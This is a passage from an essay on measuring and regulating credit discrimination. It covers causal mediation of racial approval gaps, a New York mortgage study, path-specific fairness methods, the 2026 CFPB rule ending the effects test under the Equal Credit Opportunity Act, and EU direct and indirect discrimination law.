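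If everyone in the disadvantaged group who has savings would also have had them in the other group, 40% would still qualify, and the direct effect is 40 points. If having savings in one group is independent of having them in the other, only 80% of that 40% would qualify, or 32%, and the direct effect is 48 points. No data can show which assumption is right, as with the two potential test scores in the previous section.

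Interventional effects avoid the question by giving each person a debt level drawn at random from one group's distribution.

| Whose debts people receive | Approval, other group | Approval, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| The other group's | 64% | 32% |
| The disadvantaged group's | 32% | 16% |

The interventional direct effect compares the two groups when both are given the advantaged group's debts, which gives 64 − 32 = 32 points. The indirect effect compares the disadvantaged group with those debts and with its own, which gives 32 − 16 = 16 points. The two effects add up to 48 points, but the actual gap is 40. Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, note that interventional effects generally don't add up to the ordinary total effect. They still consider interventional effects more useful for policy, because a government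 can change how a mediator such as debt is distributed but can't change anyone's race.

### Mortgage denials in New York

Rajamanickam uses public records of 89,465 applications for conventional mortgages to buy homes in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants. On average, Black applicants earned less ($143,600 against $204,500), had higher debt-to-income ratios (39.1% against 36.2%) and wanted to borrow a larger share of the property's value (86.7% against 79.0%).

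The raw gap is 7.5 points. The main analysis used a sample of 30,000 applications and estimated a gap of 7.9 points.

| Part of the gap | Estimate in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | |
| – credit score | 1.6 | |
| – income | 1.4 | |
| – loan relative to property value | 0.7 | |

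Rajamanickam concludes that ending direct discrimination would leave about three quarters of the gap. The direct effect is the less certain of the two because its interval almost reaches zero.

An unrecorded factor might also explain the direct effect. The study measures this risk with an E-value, the smallest strength such a factor would need. The direct effect raises the denial rate by about a fifth, a ratio $R$ of roughly 1.2, and the formula is

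$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)},$$

which gives 1.68. The factor would need to be associated with both race and denial by a ratio of at least 1.68, after allowing for the recorded variables. The study treats values well above 2 as a sign of robustness, so its own result falls short. To bring the lower end of the interval down to zero, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough.

### Problems with the estimate

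The study claims that its method works even when unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. Zhang and colleagues contradict this, saying that existing methods for interventional effects require analysts to observe all the confounders that group membership affects, and that leaving some out can bias the results.

Zhang and colleagues are right, because Rajamanickam's proof treats the difference in denials between applicants with high and low debts as the effect of debt. If people with high debts tend to lack savings, and lenders refuse them for that reason, the calculation counts the effect of savings as an effect of debt. The study has no data on savings. Zhang and colleagues' method replaces a missing confounder with two imperfect measurements of it, one linked to the mediator and the other to the outcome. Suitable pairs may be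 hard to find in mortgage records.

Rajamanickam also calls the 1.9 points a "conservative lower bound" on the natural direct effect if worse finances never help an applicant. The savings example shows that the bound can fail even then. Suppose the lender approves anyone who has savings *or* low debts. It still approves 80% and 40%. If everyone with savings in the disadvantaged group would also have had them in the other group, the natural direct effect is zero, because people given the other group's debts would be approved 80% of the time. With randomly drawn debts, approval rates are 96% and 88%, so the interventional direct effect is 8 points, which is higher than the natural direct effect it is supposed to bound from below.

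Another weakness is that the public records don't contain credit scores, so the study inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the stated reasons for denial for everyone else. According to the study, errors in these scores probably make the indirect effect look too small. They could also make it look too large. If a denial for poor credit history lowers someone's inferred score, low scores will seem to predict denial partly because the denials produced them.

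The study matches the direct effect to disparate treatment and the indirect effect to disparate impact. The second match is reasonable, but the first goes too far. The records pool many lenders, and the 1.9-point direct effect includes every path through a variable missing from them. For example, if lenders responded to employment gaps, the resulting disparity would count as direct unless the recorded finances captured it, even if no lender considered race.

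### Resolving variables and forbidden paths

The idea of judging paths separately is older than its use in lending. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a version of the data in which the university admitted 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted fewer people, and within departments the gap disappeared. Most writers on the case accept the path from sex to admission through choice of department and would object only to a direct effect of sex.

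*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turned this reasoning into definitions. A *resolving variable*, such as department choice, is one that the protected attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A model shows *unresolved discrimination* if some causal path from the attribute to its output passes through no resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's view because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it.

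Under the alternative "benevolent" view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the attribute affects and that people have decided should not influence the outcome. Unlike the statistical tests described earlier, this definition has no cut-off, but it requires a causal graph and a decision about each variable. They also proved that no test based only on the recorded data can always detect unresolved discrimination, because two different graphs can produce identical data.

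Removing a proxy's influence requires deleting it and correcting the other features it affects. Suppose attending a college on list H lowers a person's income by $5,000, and a lender judges applicants by income. The lender would have to ignore college and add $5,000 to each H graduate's income. Now suppose H graduates earn $8,000 less on average, but $3,000 of that is because more of them belong to a group that earns less for other reasons. The right correction is still $5,000, because the college didn't cause the other $3,000.

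Nabi and Shpitser list the forbidden paths and train a model while keeping the total effect along them close to zero. In their example of a construction firm, a woman's sex and her number of children must not affect whether she is hired, but her result on a strength test may. They would not allow the same test for an accounting job. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that this kind of path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness if every path is forbidden.

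The two path-specific methods treat individuals differently. In the opening example, an applicant with $A=1$ and a debt ratio of 0.50 has a 52% chance of approval. Forbidding only the direct path raises this to 55%. If the debt path is forbidden too, Chiappa and Gillam would subtract the 0.12 that group membership adds to the debt ratio and use 0.38, which gives 61%. Nabi and Shpitser would replace the applicant's own debt with an average, so everyone in this example would get the same prediction.

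Discarding individual information reduces accuracy. Both pairs of researchers ran a test on the Adult census data, which banks might use in a similar way to estimate applicants' incomes, and blocked the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam's stayed at about 80%, but longer training reduced it to 74%, no better than a model that ignores the data. Chiappa and Gillam's correction also uses each applicant's sex, which US lenders generally can't ask about.

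### A general framework

Plečko and Bareinboim made causal graphs easier to draw. An analyst sorts variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may affect, and confounders that it doesn't affect. Arrows within each set don't matter, but the basic version assumes that no hidden factor links the sets.

A third part of the gap, the spurious effect, comes from causes or correlates of group membership. If home region explains both group and college, for example, the entire 30-point gap is spurious. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) holds that spurious effects should not count as discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim count them as evidence of disparate impact unless business necessity covers the variables involved. Their view seems closer to US law, which doesn't require group membership to have caused the difference.

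An approval gap can also be zero because separate effects cancel. In one invented example, a firm hires accountants by test score. Women do better on the test than men of the same age, but the women who apply are younger, and younger people do worse. Each effect is 14 points, and they cancel, so men and women are hired at the same rate. Whether that is fair might depend on whether women leave the profession early by choice or because of how employers treat them.

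Whether a gap counts as discrimination can depend on where a variable is placed in the causal graph. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributed most of a gap of about 17 points to relationship status, which it treated as a confounder, and concluded that there was no substantial discrimination. Chiappa and Gillam, like Nabi and Shpitser, treated marital status, a closely related variable, as a mediator on a forbidden path. Under that choice, much of a similar gap could count as discrimination.

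### Who decides whether debt is a legitimate path

Analysts must specify which paths are acceptable before using any of these methods. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue", and Plečko and Bareinboim ask the analyst for a "business necessity set". Researchers have made different choices for credit. Chiappa and Gillam, working with German credit records, treated the path from sex through savings, housing and bank account status as unfair. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give a loan example in which wealth is acceptable and only the role of zip code is unclear. A zip code may reflect segregation, but it may also indicate that a town's only large factory is about to close.

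The case for allowing the debt path is that debt affects whether people can repay. The lender didn't cause the difference in debts, and a borrower who takes on a loan they can't afford may end up worse off. In a disparate impact case, the lender would use this argument to claim business necessity.

The argument against treating debt as a resolving variable is that debts can result from discrimination. People who earned less because employers discriminated against them, or whose parents couldn't buy homes in redlined neighbourhoods, have had to borrow more. A lender that penalises their debts passes the earlier disadvantage on, and a refusal makes it harder for them to build wealth. On this view, calling debt a resolving variable would excuse 6 of the 9 points in the opening example, even though they may stem from earlier discrimination by others.

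Both arguments have merit, but the first justifies only as much weight on debt as repayment records support. Suppose those records supported a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.50. Then 3.6 of the 6 points would reflect risk, and the other 2.4 would come from penalising debt too heavily. A less discriminatory model could remove the 2.4 points without ignoring debt. Whether lenders should also bear the cost of the remaining 3.6 is a political question, which legislatures or regulators are better placed to answer than a lender's analysts.

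Lenders have an interest in classifying debt as an acceptable path, since doing so reduces the gap considered unjustified from 9 points to 3 without changing any decisions. Reporting every part of the split would help, because a reader who rejects the debt path could add its 6 points back. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) describes a spectrum of positions on which paths business necessity justifies. If it justifies none, groups should receive equal predictions on average. If it justifies all of them, a given score only has to correspond to the same risk in every group.

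### Repayment records that cover only approved borrowers

It is hard to tell how much weight a feature deserves as a predictor of repayment, because lenders see repayment only from people they approved. Suppose half of each group have steady jobs, and in both groups people with steady jobs default 5% of the time and everyone else 15%. The true default rate is then 10% in both groups. If a lender has approved everyone in group A but only people with steady jobs in group B, its records will show a default rate of 10% for group A and 5% for group B.

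An analyst who used these records would conclude that belonging to group B makes people safer borrowers, when it has no effect. The lender created the difference through past discrimination, by screening group B more strictly. If the lender had been more lenient with group B, the group would look riskier than it is. A feature that stands in for group membership would show the same false association with risk.

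If the lender recorded who had a steady job, the analyst could compare people with the same job status and find no difference between the groups. The error is harder to fix when loan officers relied on impressions they never wrote down. Half of group B never got a loan, so without further assumptions, its true default rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all the rejected people would have repaid, to 52.5%, if none would have.

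Mortgage denials don't have this problem, since the New York records include people whom lenders turned down. But Rajamanickam kept only applications that ended in a loan or a denial, which leaves out people who withdrew. If lenders more often discouraged Black applicants into withdrawing, the 7.5-point gap wouldn't include those applicants. The records also contain no defaults, so we can't tell how much of the 2.4 points that run through debt reflects a real difference in risk.

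## The 2026 US credit rule: proxies and intent

A lender that gives debt more weight than repayment records justify may widen a racial gap without meaning to. Until July 2026, US federal credit rules supported borrowers who challenged such unintended effects. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, changed that. Under the rule, using a neutral feature violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if the feature works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender meant to favour or disfavour people by that trait.

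### What the bureau removed and what it kept

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", the credit rule's name for disparate impact. In the official commentary's example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude women and minority applicants more often than others, but a lender could probably keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. The commentary also applied the effects test to neutral factors in credit scoring systems. The CFPB deleted all of this and added a sentence stating that the act does not contain an effects test.

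Under the rule's one exception, neutral criteria remain unlawful if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected trait. A bank that avoids certain postcodes to keep Black customers out still breaks the law. The CFPB didn't define "proxy", so courts will have to choose among the competing definitions.

The change follows an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

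### The wording of the credit act

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act qualified because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" protected traits, which the CFPB reads as a reference to the lender's reasons.

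Critics answer that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the court also used "because of" in that opinion, with no apparent difference in meaning. The bureau seems right about this, since few readers would take either phrase alone to settle whether intent matters.

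The critics have a stronger argument from another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Much like the credit act, it forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and contains no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. But the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after the original provision, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

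The two sides also disagree about what the provision on punitive damages implies. In setting these damages, a court must consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Critics take this to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the phrase may refer only to degrees of intention, such as "purposeful" and "knowing". This reading could later matter to lenders that know what their features reveal.

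### The history of the act

The critics' case is stronger on history. A Senate committee wrote in a 1976 report that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Congress re-enacted the whole act that year, so the report accompanied the version now in force. This weakens the objection from some supporters of the rule that the report came two years after Congress first wrote the ban on discrimination.

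Congress also declined several chances to require intent. According to one comment on the rule, a subcommittee working on the original bill dropped a definition of "discriminate" that used the phrase "invidious distinction" after a witness warned that courts might read it as requiring intent. Bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The CFPB replies that a later Congress's failure to act is weak evidence, and that a committee report is not a law.

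Lower courts have given disparate-impact claims under the act less support than fifty years of agreement might suggest. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact, neither after closely analyzing the text, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.

The CFPB also argues that the effects test pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the Constitution. The plaintiffs say that the bureau found no example of this in five decades, and they cite ordinary changes instead, such as revised policies on non-taxable income and criminal records. They add that removing needless barriers helps all borrowers and disadvantages nobody, but that claim is too strong. Upstart's monitor, for instance, was willing to recommend a model that slightly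 lowered one group's relative approval rate to raise another's much more.

The CFPB also worries that the disparate impact test discourages innovation, including the use of AI to expand credit. But a trade group whose members include Upstart told the bureau that disparate impact is a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

### The two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, is one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the act, that the CFPB ignored evidence and allowed only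 32 days for comments, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully.

The plaintiffs didn't ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it is in force. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

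A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, which is a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court is known to have ruled on the regulation yet.

If Howell finds that the CFPB's procedure was faulty, she could strike down the rule without deciding whether the act covers disparate impact. Even if the rule stands, a borrower can bring a disparate impact claim under the act and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means.

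The Fifth Circuit has had an opportunity to decide the question. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the Chamber asked the court to hold that the act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The court ruled for the defendants in August. The Chamber reports only the court's finding that the trial judge had not abused their discretion, and it would presumably have said so if the court had also ruled out disparate impact claims.

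### When a lender knows what a feature reveals

Suppose group B is a racial minority. The lender that rejects graduates of the colleges on list H tests its inputs and finds that H is much more common in group B. It also finds that H predicts default, so it keeps using H.

Under the effects test, the lender would have had to justify H whatever its motives. Under the new rule, a borrower has to prove that the lender intended to disadvantage people by race. The lender will say it only wanted to avoid defaults.

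Knowing that something will happen is different from intending it. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and legislators knew that the law would exclude women. The court upheld it because a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

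On that standard, a lender that knows only that H is more common in group B has probably not broken the new rule. The CFPB's remark about punitive damages supports the opposite reading, since the bureau describes "knowing" violations as one degree of intentional ones. But the bureau was explaining how a court sets damages once a lender has broken the law, so a borrower could quote the remark, but it probably wouldn't outweigh *Feeney*.

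The reason H predicts default is more important. In world one, where college itself matters, the lender can truthfully say that it would use H even if every applicant were the same race. In world two, where only group matters, H is useful only because it separates group B from group A. A lender that knows this and keeps H is using race to predict default, even if its ultimate aim is profit.

Profit has not excused such reasoning in employment law. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles city department that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The department was not hostile to women and its statistics were correct, but it still treated people differently because of their sex. A lender could reply that the pension fund used sex openly, whereas a list of colleges also excludes some members of group A. That makes intent harder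 to prove, but it doesn't change the lender's purpose in using H.

| What the lender knows | Under the effects test | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it never tested H | Must justify H | Not liable |
| H is more common in group B but predicts default within each group | Must justify H, and probably can if no good alternative exists | Probably not liable |
| H predicts default only by indicating group | Must justify H, which is difficult | Unsettled, with a good argument for liability |
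| H excludes group B, which is why the lender chose it | Liable | Liable |

The rule covers proxies that are intentionally "applied" as well as those intentionally designed, so a lender that adopted H without discriminatory intent could become liable by keeping it with that intent. Turning down an equally accurate model with a smaller gap would be evidence of such intent, though not proof. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that statistical gaps alone can't establish disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts.

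The rule changes nothing for features that mark a group no law protects. If a shop refused an Android user credit because of their phone, the user had no claim under the effects test either, unless using phone type also disadvantaged a protected group.

### Whether lenders will stop testing

The first row of the table suggests that lenders have a worrying incentive not to test H. A lender that never tests H can't know that it is a proxy, so the new rule leaves it with little risk of liability under the credit act. A careful lender that runs the better test, comparing default rates within each group, may create the evidence that a borrower needs. Congress tried to encourage testing in 1996 by making some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. But Regulation B limits this protection to tests that produce new data, such as sending paired applicants to a branch,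 so it doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files.

According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint, the Consumer Bankers Association and the Chamber of Commerce said in comments that lenders might stop looking for disparities for fear that the CFPB would treat any attempt to reduce them as disparate treatment.

Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race, as regulators did in the Ally case, to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Elsewhere in the rule, it cites lenders' analyses of how their policies affect protected groups as part of its constitutional concern. It didn't forbid these analyses, but a cautious lawyer might advise a lender against starting one.

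Some evidence suggests that testing has already declined. BLDS and SolasAI say they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. Both have an interest in saying so, because they are plaintiffs and must show that the rule harms them in order to challenge it. They don't give figures in the main account of their losses. But one commenter predicted that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Law firm guidance in Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* likewise advises lenders to focus on disparate treatment and proxies but not to abandon disparate impact analysis.

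### Where disparate impact still applies

Mortgage lenders still have a strong reason to test. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build or improve a home and loans secured on one, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on these claims, but it can't overrule the court. Borrowers still bring disparate impact claims. In February, a federal appeals court revived a class action over a large credit union's mortgages, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal's mortgage lending practices* (2026).

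But the housing act doesn't list age or marital status, so it wouldn't help an older borrower whom a mortgage model penalised for the year of their degree. It also doesn't cover car loans, credit cards or most personal and student loans. Federal agencies have now given up cases like the Ally investigation, which relied on disparate impact.

State law fills part of this gap. NCLC notes that every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it, and Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest after the executive order. Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025) reports that 21 attorneys general had urged the CFPB not to go ahead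 with the federal change.

Federal enforcement has shrunk further. The Department of Justice's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion written in June for the Federal Trade Commission, reached the same conclusion as the CFPB. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported on 7 August that the commission, which oversees many nonbank lenders, had since stopped enforcing disparate impact.

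An agency can't remove disparate impact from employment law, as the CFPB did from the credit rule, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, including who has to prove what. The executive order can stop federal agencies from bringing disparate impact cases, but rejected applicants can still sue over race or sex, and some states have added laws on hiring software. An employer that used list H would have to justify it, while a car lender in a state without its own disparate impact rule might not.

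### European law and the Dekker case

A lender's state of mind matters much less in the European Union, where indirect discrimination does not require intent. If list H put a racial group at a particular disadvantage, the lender would have to show that the list served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it, whether or not anyone had tested the list.

Direct discrimination doesn't require intention either, as the EU's Court of Justice established in a case about pregnancy. In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch training centre and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate, but the centre rejected her because its insurer would not reimburse her pay during maternity leave and it couldn't afford a replacement. All the candidates were women, so the centre had not chosen a man over her.

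The court ruled in 1990 that this was direct discrimination. Only women can be refused a job because they are pregnant, so the refusal was based on sex, and the employer couldn't justify it by the cost or the absence of male candidates. Dekker also didn't have to prove that the employer was at fault. In the US, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Congress responded in 1978 by adding pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex discrimination.

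Weerts and colleagues apply the reasoning in *Dekker* to algorithms as a two-part test. Under this test, an algorithm discriminates directly if a feature, or a combination of features, is inseparable from a protected trait and the algorithm uses that link, even if it found the feature on its own and its developers never noticed. A hiring model that learned to reject people who had taken maternity leave might therefore be unlawful in the EU regardless of what its developers intended. The 2026 US rule also has two parts, but the second concerns the lender's intention.

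Most features are less closely tied to a trait than pregnancy is to sex, and for these the reason for using a feature can matter in Europe too. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with less than two metres in other districts. The company said that people in the Roma district tampered with meters. The Court of Justice held that the placement would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify it.

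A European lender that kept list H would be in a similar position. Not knowing what H revealed would be no defence, so the lender would have good reason to find out. But EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which might make the test hard to run.
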